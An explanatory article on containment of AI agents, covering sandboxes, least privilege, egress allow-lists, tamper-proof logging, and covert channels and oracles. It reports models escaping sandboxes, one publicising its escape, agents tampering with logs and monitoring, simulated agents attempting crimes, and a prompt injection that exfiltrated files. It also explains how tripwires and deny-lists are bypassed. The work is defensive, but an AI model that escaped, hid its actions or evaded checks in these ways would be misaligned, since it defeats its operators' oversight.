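# Containment methods for AI systems and their limits

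## What it means to contain an AI system

Containing an AI system means enforcing limits, from outside the system, on what it can reach, do and communicate, so that harm stays bounded even if the system behaves badly. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers run untrusted programs inside restricted environments. It has become a practical matter for AI because many models now work as agents, which take actions through tools, such as running code or using websites. An ordinary chatbot only produces text for a person to act on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and counted a product as an agent only if it had write access to a computer, could choose its own tools, and had some ability to plan and to work without constant supervision.

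The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes how using an agent to update the software on a company's computers can go wrong. The company gives the agent permission to write anywhere in the file system. An insider outside the privileged IT group then asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The agent does both without malfunctioning, because it was asked to and its permissions allow it.

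A contained version of the same agent could write only to the folders where software is installed. The operating system would block the deletion, even if the model had come up with it unprompted. This restriction is an example of a boundary, which is any enforced line between what an agent may and may not reach. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that puts boundaries around an agent's files, tools and network.

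An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with its access. For the agent in the guidance, this includes damage to every file on every company machine. With the narrower permission, it shrinks to whatever a botched or malicious software installation can do, which is still a lot. Anthropic's engineering account, *How we contain Claude across products*, splits the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the blast radius grows with every new capability and permission. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier.

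### Alignment, oversight and refusal

Alignment means making a system's own aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. An aligned update agent would refuse to delete the logs, or at least ask why someone wanted them deleted. Alignment concerns what a model tends to do, so the evidence for it is a rate. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark of prompt injection (text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction), attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on roughly 0.1% of single attempts and on 5–6% of targets after 100 adaptive attempts. A folder permission has no comparable rate, because its failures come from wrong configuration or bugs in the software enforcing it rather than from the model's tendencies.

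One can tell the two apart by imagining the model replaced with the most hostile one possible and everything else left unchanged. The limits that would still hold are containment. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) turn this test into a formal method. They treat the model as a source of arbitrary actions and check whether the software between it and the world enforces the rules for every action it could emit. They compare this software to a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set threshold whatever caused the pressure to rise. They also note that such a boundary can block a network connection, a payment or a destructive file operation, but cannot enforce truthfulness. If the update agent reports that it has patched every machine, a boundary that keeps it out of the logs cannot make that report true.

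Oversight means watching what a system does and approving or stopping it. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a prison analogy to separate it from other ways of restricting a system. The guards are oversight, and the bars are a more static way of hardening the environment. In practice the two are often mixed, as when software blocks a command until a person clicks "allow". Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of the permission prompts they saw, and that they paid less attention to each prompt as they got more of them. An approval prompt is therefore best thought of as a barrier whose strength depends on how carefully the user reviews each request.

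The remaining alternative is to refuse to build or release a system. This also means giving up the work it would do, so containment is for cases where someone wants that work done. A company that never deploys an update agent, for example, has no agent to contain but also gets no updates from one.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses a rival, much more demanding definition. Under it, a machine is containable if some control strategy stops the machine from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict that its program will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. That strategy has to distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones. A folder permission refuses all writes to the logs, including harmless ones, so an impossibility result about making that distinction perfectly does not automatically apply to it.

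### Bostrom's classification of control methods

Most writing on the subject takes its categories from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses how people could control a system smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. He divided the methods into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits the system so that "whatever its motivations might be, it cannot pose a threat", as the philosopher John Danaher summarizes it in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014). Motivation selection tries to give the system goals that make it safe. The table below uses the list of methods in Alfonseca and colleagues, and its last column applies the definition of containment given above.

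| Class | Method | How it works | Containment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Restricts the system's physical and informational contact with the world | Yes |
| Capability control | Incentives | Makes the system depend on rewards that humans control | No |
| Capability control | Stunting | Runs the system on inferior hardware or inferior data | In part |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Shut the system down automatically if it becomes too dangerous | Yes, if the system cannot reach them |
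| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Programs ethical principles into the system | No |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Teaches the system to behave within certain constraints | No |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Gives the system a procedure for selecting better moral rules | No |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Adds AI to an already benign system, such as a human brain | No |

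Boxing is clearly containment, but incentives differ from the other methods in Bostrom's first class. A reward restrains a system only if the system wants it and expects to get it. A hostile model might not care about the reward, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that a superintelligence might not trust humans to deliver it. Carlsmith similarly divides control of a system's options into closing off harmful options and making the cooperative option more attractive. Only closing off options is containment, though he includes in it limits on the model's own capabilities as well as limits on its environment.

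Only some forms of stunting count as containment. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, mentions limiting the system's information as one form of stunting. Keeping the company's network plans away from the update agent counts because it is an outside limit on what the agent can reach. Training a weaker model in the first place may well be sensible, but it changes the system itself, so it is a decision about what to build rather than a form of containment.

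Tripwires combine a monitor with an automatic stop. For example, a process might cut off the update agent as soon as it touches a log file. The monitor is a kind of oversight. The stop counts as containment as long as the agent cannot switch it off, a condition that is easy to get wrong. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) point out that a system in full control of its own hardware could bypass or remove its tripwires. They propose boundaries inside the container to keep the system from disabling the tripwires or learning where they are.

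### Three sources of failure

What does a boundary have to protect against? Anthropic sorts the risks by where the trouble starts.

Sometimes the harm starts with the user. A malicious insider with few privileges might get a highly privileged agent to delete logs that the insider could not delete directly, which security engineers call a "confused deputy" attack. An administrator can do as much damage without malice by telling the agent to run a destructive command they don't understand.

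AI systems can sometimes cause harm that nobody asked for. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they cause reboots. Anthropic has seen Claude models get out of a sandbox to finish an assigned task. According to Anthropic, this problem remains in more capable models, which make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around a restriction, including ways that nobody thought to forbid.

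An outside attacker could also cause the trouble. The attacker could plant a prompt injection in release notes that the update agent reads, or use conventional hacking to break into the software that runs the agent. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses and so gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments.

A boundary can block a harmful action without anyone identifying its source. Anthropic observes that if passwords never enter the sandbox, they cannot be stolen from it, whether the cause is a user, an inventive model or an attacker. Similarly, the Directorate recommends isolating agents in enclaves with no write access to logs, which prevents them from deleting logs, whatever the cause. That measure does not stop an agent with permission to change update settings from disabling updates. A boundary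 therefore protects against all three sources, but only for the actions it blocks.

### From confined programs to agents that run code

The idea predates any AI system that needed containing. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a program from passing its user's data to anyone else, and observed that confinement is a constraint someone imposes when the program runs, "not an intrinsic property of a program". The definition used here extends this idea to more kinds of limits.

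Writers on superintelligence took up the idea decades later and mostly doubted it. The author Vernor Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described a role-play by text chat in which one person plays an AI in a box and another plays the gatekeeper who can let it out. The wiki entry *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, lists five such games by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin. Both men persuaded many, but not all, of their gatekeepers to open the box. The games are weak evidence about machines, since both players were human and Yudkowsky never published his transcripts, but they drew attention to the people around the box. Others proposed an "oracle" that would only answer questions. In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested restricting the answers to yes or no, and still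 concluded that an AI should never leave its box.

James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy then treated containment as an engineering problem. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) covers how to build a container for safely testing an artificial general intelligence, a system about as able as a person across most mental tasks, when nobody yet knows its motivations. In their 2017 guidelines, they treat boxing, confinement and containment as the same thing, barriers that prevent a system from taking certain actions. They present containment as a tool for testing and developing systems that have other, more robust safety properties, and agree with the sceptics that it is not a long-term solution.

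The guidelines also grade containment by how much it hinders the people doing the work. Heavy containment is meant for a superintelligence and imposes severe restrictions, such as limiting the system to a handful of shuffled yes-or-no answers or putting the data centre in a very inaccessible place. Medium containment adds a modest burden, for instance by stopping the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Light containment has to be simple and convenient, or people won't use it. It includes firewalls, virtual machines (software imitations of a separate computer) and software sandboxes. The three researchers did not expect light containment to suffice for a superintelligence. Every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years.

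Commercial agents arrived first, in large numbers, and they run in roughly light containment. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, 24 were released or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's chat product now writes and runs code as an ordinary function, using a temporary container on isolated servers, while its desktop agent for general office work runs code in a virtual machine on the user's own computer. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of sandboxing or virtual-machine isolation for only 9 of the 30 products. They relied on public information and corrections from the developers, so some of the others may have sandboxes that nobody has described, and a buyer would have no way of knowing.

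### Hard cases

Withholding an AI model from release prevents a good deal of possible misuse by keeping outside customers away from it, but it doesn't limit what the model can reach where it does run. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of its model Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the potential damage too great. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company's safety report on the model, says that staff were using it broadly inside the company, often with more access and less human interaction than earlier models got. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights an episode from the same report in which an earlier version of the model escaped a constrained environment and then publicised its success on public websites. If the company had put the only copy on a disconnected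 machine, the model would have been contained by the disconnection, not by the decision against release.

A read-only database account is a form of containment, even though it involves no sandbox or isolation. Suppose the update agent checks the company's inventory for machines that need patches, using an account that can read records but not change them. The database would reject any change the agent attempted, even if the model were hostile, provided the model could not find the password to a more powerful account. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource, which it assigns to sandboxing, and what the agent may do once there, which it calls bounded authority. The distinction is useful for engineers, but both are limits enforced from outside. Anthropic's view is that an agent with read-only access can be deployed far more broadly than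 one that can write to a live database. However, the account only prevents changes, so the agent can still read everything in the inventory and pass it on. Lampson had already shown that a program with only permission to read certain files can leak data.

A developer might train an update agent never to touch a log file, but give it an account that can delete every log in the company. Bostrom would classify this training as domesticity. However firm the habit, the training is alignment rather than containment, because it leaves the blast radius unchanged.

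An experiment with simulated towns suggests that agents' behavior can depend heavily on the underlying model when nothing enforces the rules. The company Emergence AI ran five copies of a town for 15 days from the same starting conditions. Four were each populated by a single model, and the fifth by a mixture. Each town had a constitution, a police station and a tool for reporting crimes, but by design a report had no effect. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that one town settled into stable government by discussion. The town of Grok agents turned violent and lost all ten agents within four days. A town of GPT-5-mini agents also lost all ten, with little violence.

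Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town, filled it with Grok agents and added a rule that checked each action before it took effect. Under the strict version of the rule, no crimes occurred in any run. The setup partly guaranteed this result, since the rule refuses the actions that the study counts as crimes, and the agents had no way to attack the enforcement mechanism, which two of the researchers had designed. The refusals are more informative because they show that the agents still attempted crimes, 341 of them across 18 runs.

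## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

The rule that prevented crimes in the rebuilt town worked because every action had to pass through it first. A commercial agent's actions also pass through several layers of software before they affect anything, and engineers can set limits at each layer.

### From the model to the network

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents handle such requests. The agent's runtime, the program that connects the model to its tools, combines the request with saved notes and tool descriptions into one text. It sends this text to the model, which can only reply with more text. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a command to run the tests, the runtime executes it, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to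 the model. This loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps.

The runtime can check each tool request before acting on it, so it is the earliest place to set a boundary. However, the test command starts a new process, which can start others. NVIDIA points out in its advice to developers that the runtime cannot monitor or control those processes, and that attackers often use an approved tool to call a restricted one.

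The operating system avoids this blind spot because its core, the kernel, controls files and network connections, and every process has to request access to them through system calls. If the kernel blocks writes outside the project folder, neither the test command nor anything it starts can write there. Traffic leaving the machine can then go through a proxy, which checks each request before forwarding it. Finally, the service at the other end applies its own permissions. For instance, a code-hosting site might let the agent's account propose changes but not merge them.

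A tool's output goes into the same text as the developer's instructions. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents and found that all of them mix trusted and untrusted material this way, so one tool's output can steer the next tool call. All four also enforce file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. A conventional operating system puts its rules in the kernel, where the programs a careless user might run can't reach them. Pirch and colleagues recommend treating the model like that user. Podala Narasimha's design for agents on company servers, described in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), starts from the same premise that "the model is not a security boundary".

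A deny-list blocks specific dangerous commands, but it often leaves workarounds open. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, describes a test of 1,709 deny-lists from GitHub. A language model proposed workarounds, and the testers tried them in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of workaround. An allow-list permits only the destinations or actions it names, so nobody has to think of every dangerous command in advance.

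### What each kind of sandbox depends on

How well a sandbox holds depends largely on what it shares with the computer it runs on, known as the host.

| Type | What it has of its own | What it shares with the host | What must not fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | A restricted set of permissions | The kernel, and any files the rules allow | The host's kernel and the sandbox's rules |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and network | The kernel | The host's kernel and the container software |
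| Container with a substitute kernel, such as gVisor | A program that answers system calls in the kernel's place | The real kernel, through fewer system calls | The substitute kernel and the host's kernel behind it |
| Virtual machine | A complete kernel | The physical machine, divided up by a hypervisor | The hypervisor and the host |
| Confidential virtual machine | A complete kernel and memory that the host cannot read | The physical machine and its schedule | The processor and its firmware |

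In a process sandbox, the agent's commands run as ordinary programs under extra kernel rules. macOS has Seatbelt for this, and Linux has tools such as bubblewrap. The process sandbox in Wang and Zheng's *Sandlock* (2026) starts in about 6 milliseconds on their workstation, compared with roughly 100 for a microVM (a stripped-down virtual machine) and 300 for a Docker container. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so the delays add up. The tradeoff for this speed is that the sandbox's security depends completely on the host's kernel.

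A container shares its host's kernel, although it looks like a separate computer from the inside. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five sandbox products and found that the container-based one reported the same kernel version as its host. An agent in a container can therefore reach any kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger. If the agent is in a virtual machine and takes over the kernel inside it, it still has to get through the hypervisor.

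An ordinary virtual machine has no protection against its host, which controls its memory. A confidential virtual machine uses processor features to keep its memory private from the host, although the host still decides when the machine runs and can stop it. Cloud customers use confidential virtual machines to protect their data from the cloud provider. They can also protect the software that supervises an agent if the agent takes over the host.

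Knowing a sandbox's type isn't enough to judge how strong a particular product is. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked 14 features of the kind that past attacks on kernels and containers had used. Code inside the sandbox could reach 5 of them in gVisor, 7 in a microVM product built on Firecracker, 11 in the container, and 11 and 12 in two other microVM products. Exploiting a feature is much harder than reaching it, and a microVM's separate kernel and hypervisor still add some protection. But the three microVM products differed enough that a buyer learns less than they might expect from hearing that a product runs in a virtual machine.

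Slow updates may matter more than any of this. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the developers of the underlying isolation software typically had a fix ready on the day of a coordinated disclosure. Products built on that software lagged by zero to more than 471 days, and outsiders could not determine the lag for one hosted service. A lack of published vulnerabilities is also weak evidence of security. One of the microVM engines had none, but it also had no public programme of automated bug-hunting and no academic study, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov left it out of that ranking.

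### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each program only the access its task needs. For a coding agent's file access, this usually means letting it write only in the project folder. Reading needs limits too, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Code sandbox by default lets commands read the entire computer except certain denied folders, so a cautious user has to add their own exclusions.

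In a February 2026 internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic notes that the model's defences are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, and here the user had pasted in the instruction. Blocking either access to the credentials folder or the outgoing request would have prevented the leak.

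A sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, an agent could send out any sensitive file it can read, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

The access a task needs also changes as it proceeds. Installing software packages requires the network, but running the tests afterwards may not. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can withdraw network access after the installation, or split a job into stages with different permissions. The split is meant to avoid what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which one agent has private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. For example, a stage that reads web pages might have no network access, while a stage with network access never sees those pages. The kernel enforces the separation,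 so it doesn't depend on the model detecting a malicious instruction. But someone has to divide the task sensibly, and some tasks are hard to divide.

Yes-or-no permission to use a tool is often too coarse. Podala Narasimha considers agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. An agent might need to change how many copies of a program are running, but setting the number to zero would shut the program down. He proposes a rule in the management interface that lets the agent change the number but not set it to zero. The agent can't reach that interface directly, so it sends requests to separate tool servers, which hold the credentials. He reports no measurements of the design's overhead or of how well it stops attacks.

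Keeping credentials out of the sandbox prevents them from being stolen from it, but takes some engineering. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the token that gives access to the user's GitHub account, and no copy exists in the sandbox's files or memory. The software inside gets a limited credential for communicating with the proxy. When the agent submits changes, the proxy verifies this credential, checks details such as the destination branch, attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

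The agent can still use a token it cannot read, however. If the proxy forwarded every request unchecked, the agent could do anything the token allows, including deleting a repository. Keeping secrets outside the agent's environment protects them from theft, but the proxy also has to check requests to guard against misuse.

### Putting enforcement and logs out of reach

A boundary is not much use if the agent can rewrite it, which can happen through ordinary file edits. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a sandboxed session with write access to Claude Code's configuration files could add settings that run outside the sandbox at the next launch. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, never lets its agent write to the folder that holds hooks for Git, the version-control system, because these scripts run outside the sandbox.

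Logs need the same protection, since an agent that can edit them can hide what it did. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026) cites audits that found agents disabling monitoring and tampering with logs. Its design assumes that the agent has already broken out of its sandbox and taken control of the operating system around it.

Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines. One holds the agent and its tools, and the other, the Airlock machine, holds the access rules, the credentials, the logging software and a supervisor program that decides on requests. The agent's machine has no usable network connection or disk of its own. It can reach outside only through a communication channel and a file system that the Airlock machine serves. The processor and its firmware keep the two machines' memory separate and prevent the host from reading what passes between them.

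When the coding agent tries to download a package, the request travels over the channel to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the destination and type of request against the rules and, if they are allowed, opens the connection from the Airlock machine's network interface. The agent has only placeholder credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones for approved destinations. File requests go through a similar check. A hostile agent can forge requests or corrupt its own kernel, but the supervisor treats everything from the agent's side as untrusted.

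The Airlock machine also logs file activity and network connections. It links the records cryptographically, so that nobody can alter one unnoticed, and copies them to an append-only ledger on a remote service. A new encrypted web connection opens only after its record has reached the ledger. If an attacker later takes over the Airlock machine as well, the records already in the ledger survive. The attacker could suppress a few seconds of records that had not yet left the machine, and nothing logged after the takeover can be trusted.

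These guarantees depend on the processor, its firmware, all the software in the Airlock machine, and the user choosing sensible rules. Airlock can't detect whether a permitted action is harmful, and it doesn't prevent misuse of an approved remote service. Abdollahi and colleagues note that such a service might repeat a credential in its reply, revealing it to the agent. The design also doesn't close every covert channel (a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it).

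The slowdown appears modest. Across 12 tasks with six runs each, the average time was 91.4 seconds, 7% longer than the 85.7 seconds needed when everything ran in one virtual machine. The remote ledger added another 4%. Bulk data transfers between the two machines were much slower, but waiting for the AI model took up most of the time in both set-ups. No commercial processor with the required Arm features was available, so the researchers used a development board that emulated them. The case for security rests on a written analysis rather than experiments, so it is not yet known how well the design withstands determined attackers.

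### Anthropic's three products

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it contains Claude in three products, each for a different kind of user. Its chat product, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary container that uses gVisor. Claude could do very little damage there, but the range of things it can do is also very small because it has no access to the user's own files.

Claude Code runs on the developer's computer and needs access to their files and tools. Anthropic first relied on permission prompts for writing files, running commands and using the network. Within weeks it saw approval fatigue. Users approved 93% of prompts and became less attentive to them. Anthropic then added a process sandbox that lets commands write inside the project folder but blocks the network by default. Commands that stay within these limits don't need a prompt, and the number of prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's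 internal use. This figure doesn't measure harm, but it matters for safety because a person who sees fewer prompts has a better chance of reading each one.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate by August, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they evidently do read some things. Better evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what it was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

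The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the testers were in a purpose-built environment and had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. But even if real users were several times more careful, they would let many dangerous commands through. An automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands, far more than the testers did. The reviewer is still a model, though, and it missed the other 11%. Anthropic says that it isn't an isolation boundary.

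Claude Cowork, the desktop agent for office work, serves people who may not be able to judge a command. Anthropic therefore put it in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user selects, and kept the user's credentials outside. In the original version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant exceptions. Any failure to start the virtual machine made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept code execution inside.

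Strong isolation can make an agent harder to oversee. Companies often run security software that watches for suspicious activity on employees' computers, but this software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic had not planned for this side effect. Administrators can retrieve records afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### What an allow-list entry permits

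Egress control restricts what data or requests may leave a sandbox, usually with an allow-list of approved addresses. The list for Anthropic's Cowork had to include Anthropic's own service because the product needs it to reach the model. An outside researcher showed that data could leak through this approved address. Claude followed hidden instructions in a malicious file in the user's folder and uploaded other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the list, so the data got out even though the sandbox, in Anthropic's words, "worked perfectly".

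Anthropic now regards each entry on the list of approved addresses as permission to use every function at that address. It had previously thought of the list as a set of safe places to contact. The model's service also accepts file uploads from any account, so approving its address allowed those uploads too. Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential, which prevents Claude from acting through someone else's account.

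Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a path for data to leave. Its standard proxy for Claude Code checks only the hostname supplied by the program inside the sandbox, not the encrypted contents. Wang and Zheng's system can apply rules to the type of request and the exact path on a site, so an agent could be allowed to read a page but not post to it. For these rules to work on encrypted traffic, the sandbox has to accept the proxy's certificate, which lets the proxy read everything. This improves control but adds another program that handles sensitive data and could fail.

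Anthropic's wider lesson from the Cowork leak is that the established parts of its products, including gVisor and the hypervisors, held, while the allow-list proxy it built itself failed. Claude Code had a comparable problem in the code Anthropic wrote to enforce users' trust decisions. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code from a downloaded project run before the user had agreed to trust it.

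Other evidence mostly supports this lesson, though standard components have flaws too. Rashidi describes a 2026 hacking contest in Berlin where participants demonstrated real vulnerabilities in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, all recently written products. But he also confirmed a flaw in runc, a widely used container program, that had allowed escapes to the host before its developers patched it. Abdollahi and colleagues likewise cite agents that escaped from containers and virtual machines through bugs and configuration errors. The advantage of standard components is that many more people have attacked them and fixed the flaws they found, but this helps only those who install the fixes.

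### A worked example

A coding agent that repairs bugs in an online shop's website might initially run under a developer's own account, with no sandbox or approval prompts. The table shows what the agent needs for this work and how much its access could be narrowed.

| What the agent needs | What the company grants | Blast radius before | Blast radius after |
|---|---|---|---|
| To read and edit the website's code | One project folder, minus settings and scripts that run automatically | Every file the developer can change | One copy of the project |
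| To run tests | Commands inside a disposable virtual machine | The developer's whole laptop | The virtual machine |
| To install packages | Downloads from the company's own package store | Downloads from, and uploads to, any site | A bad package running inside the virtual machine |
| To check how the site handles orders | A read-only account on a test database of invented customers | Theft or deletion of live customer records | Exposure of invented records |
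| To submit a repair | A proxy that holds the token and accepts changes to one branch | Every repository the developer can change | One branch awaiting review |
| To consult the AI model | A proxy that accepts only this session's credential | Files sent to any account on the model's service | Files sent to the company's own account |

The agent can still fix the bug under these limits. The remaining risk is mostly in the code itself. The agent could damage its copy of the project, which the company can restore, or submit a repair with a hidden flaw, which a reviewer might miss. If a developer runs the new code on an unprotected laptop, any harm it does is no longer confined to the virtual machine. The branch also has to be in a private repository, because a push to a public one would publish whatever the agent put in it.

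The entries also depend on one another. If the project folder contained a password for the live database, the read-only test account would protect very little. Someone therefore has to list the agent's permissions and also look for credentials in the places it can read.

### Do tight limits make agents useless?

Developers have good reasons to dislike sandboxes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Some common tools, including Docker, don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. The problem is clearer in the claude.ai container, where much of the safety comes from keeping Claude away from files that would make it more useful.

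An agent that has to wait for permission isn't very useful. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, found that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, because they ask for permission only when they need to go outside the sandbox. A sandbox can therefore let an agent do more on its own, since more of its actions are safe enough to run without approval. Cursor and Anthropic both sell these products, so they have an interest in reporting this benefit, but the explanation is plausible and their figures agree on the direction of the effect.

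The objection is much stronger for tasks whose purpose is to change something valuable. An agent that repairs a live database has to be able to write to it, and a sandbox can't make those changes harmless. The company can limit write access to certain tables, keep backups or require approval for each change. Beyond that, it has to accept the remaining risk or leave the job to a person. Many users don't have even these options. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent systems, which found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and approving its actions constantly.

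OpenAI has adopted a practical compromise for its own use of its coding agent, Codex. It runs Codex in a sandbox, allows the network destinations it expects the agent to need, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Routine work continues without interruption, and people review the requests that might need attention.

It is hard to say how many people run their agents in a sandbox. The best available figure comes from *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which surveyed 68 users of coding agents. Of these, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Among those who had never used one, 60% had never considered it and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Current and former users complained most about getting networks to work, setting everything up from scratch and sharing files with the host, though 9 of the 26 current users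 reported no significant difficulty.

Prasakis recruited respondents from his professional network, a startup community and university forums, and a third of them worked in security. He treats the results as anecdotal. People in security probably use sandboxes more than most, which would make the true share lower than his figure. But 26 of the 68 respondents used Codex, which OpenAI says runs in a sandbox by default, with network access off, so some may have been using a sandbox without realising it.

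According to Anthropic's usage data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Anthropic tells users in its documentation to run that mode only inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime, but the data don't show how many do.

Default settings probably make a large difference, given how many of Prasakis's respondents had never thought about sandboxes. Zed and Codex restrict their agents by default, but users have to switch on Claude Code's sandbox, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the sandbox fails to start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default displays a warning and runs the commands without it. A setting can make it stop instead.

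## Limiting what a contained system can tell the outside

Even the strictest sandbox must let out some output for the agent to be useful, such as a test result, a report or a finished program. Any of these can carry information that the operators didn't mean to release, or lead a reader to do something harmful. Network restrictions control where data may go, but not what the permitted output contains.

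### Lampson's confinement problem

In 1973 Lampson described a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. For example, a taxpayer might use a program on a shared computer to calculate what she owes. The program needs her income, which its owner would also like to know. If the program miscalculates, she can use the wrong figures as evidence for a complaint, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem and sorted the possible routes into storage, legitimate and covert channels.

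A storage channel is anything the program can write to and an outsider can read. The simplest example is a file containing the taxpayer's income, left in the owner's folder. Lampson also showed how a program that may only read files can leak. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A program can therefore send a 1 or a 0 by holding a file open or leaving it closed, and an accomplice can read the signal by trying to open the same file.

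Legitimate channels can carry more information than intended. For instance, the program's owner has to receive a copy of the taxpayer's bill, so the program could encode the taxpayer's income in the number of cents. Lampson thought that a strict format for bills could reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take much more work.

A covert channel is a feature of a system that can carry information although it was not meant to carry any. A program can, for instance, slow down and speed up the whole computer by alternating between heavy and light work, and another program can receive a message by timing the changes. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. Lampson pointed out that noise does not make such a channel safe. With suitable encoding, a message can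 get through however small the effect, as long as it isn't zero, although it may take a very long time. Later writers often count hidden uses of storage as covert channels too.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the program keeps no memory between runs and never calls another program. He considered this impractical, since even a routine request to the operating system can leak something. His alternative for legitimate and covert channels was to let the customer decide what goes into them. The customer could calculate her own bill from a published price list, and the program's owner could refuse the job if the price was wrong. To prevent leaks through changes in the computer's speed, the operating system could make the program follow an agreed pattern by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity. This can use a lot of computing resources, so a customer who can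 tolerate some leakage might settle for a cap on its rate.

All of these remedies require someone to know that the channel exists. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and later discoveries support his doubt. *The AGI Containment Problem* cites a 2015 demonstration in which software made a computer's memory emit radio interference that a reprogrammed phone could pick up, with no network connection between them. Babcock and colleagues suggest that an AI might similarly signal by varying its power consumption or hide messages in the images it produces. These channels need a receiver that knows what to look for, so they are less worrying for a lone system with no accomplice than for many agents on shared machines.

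### A system that only answers questions

Lampson wanted to protect private data, but people who write about superintelligence worry more about what an answer might cause its reader to do. Their best-known proposal is the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

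A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives a good reason to try anyway. Libertarians and communists would want to build different values into an AI that acts on its own, but they could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper then goes through a series of safeguards.

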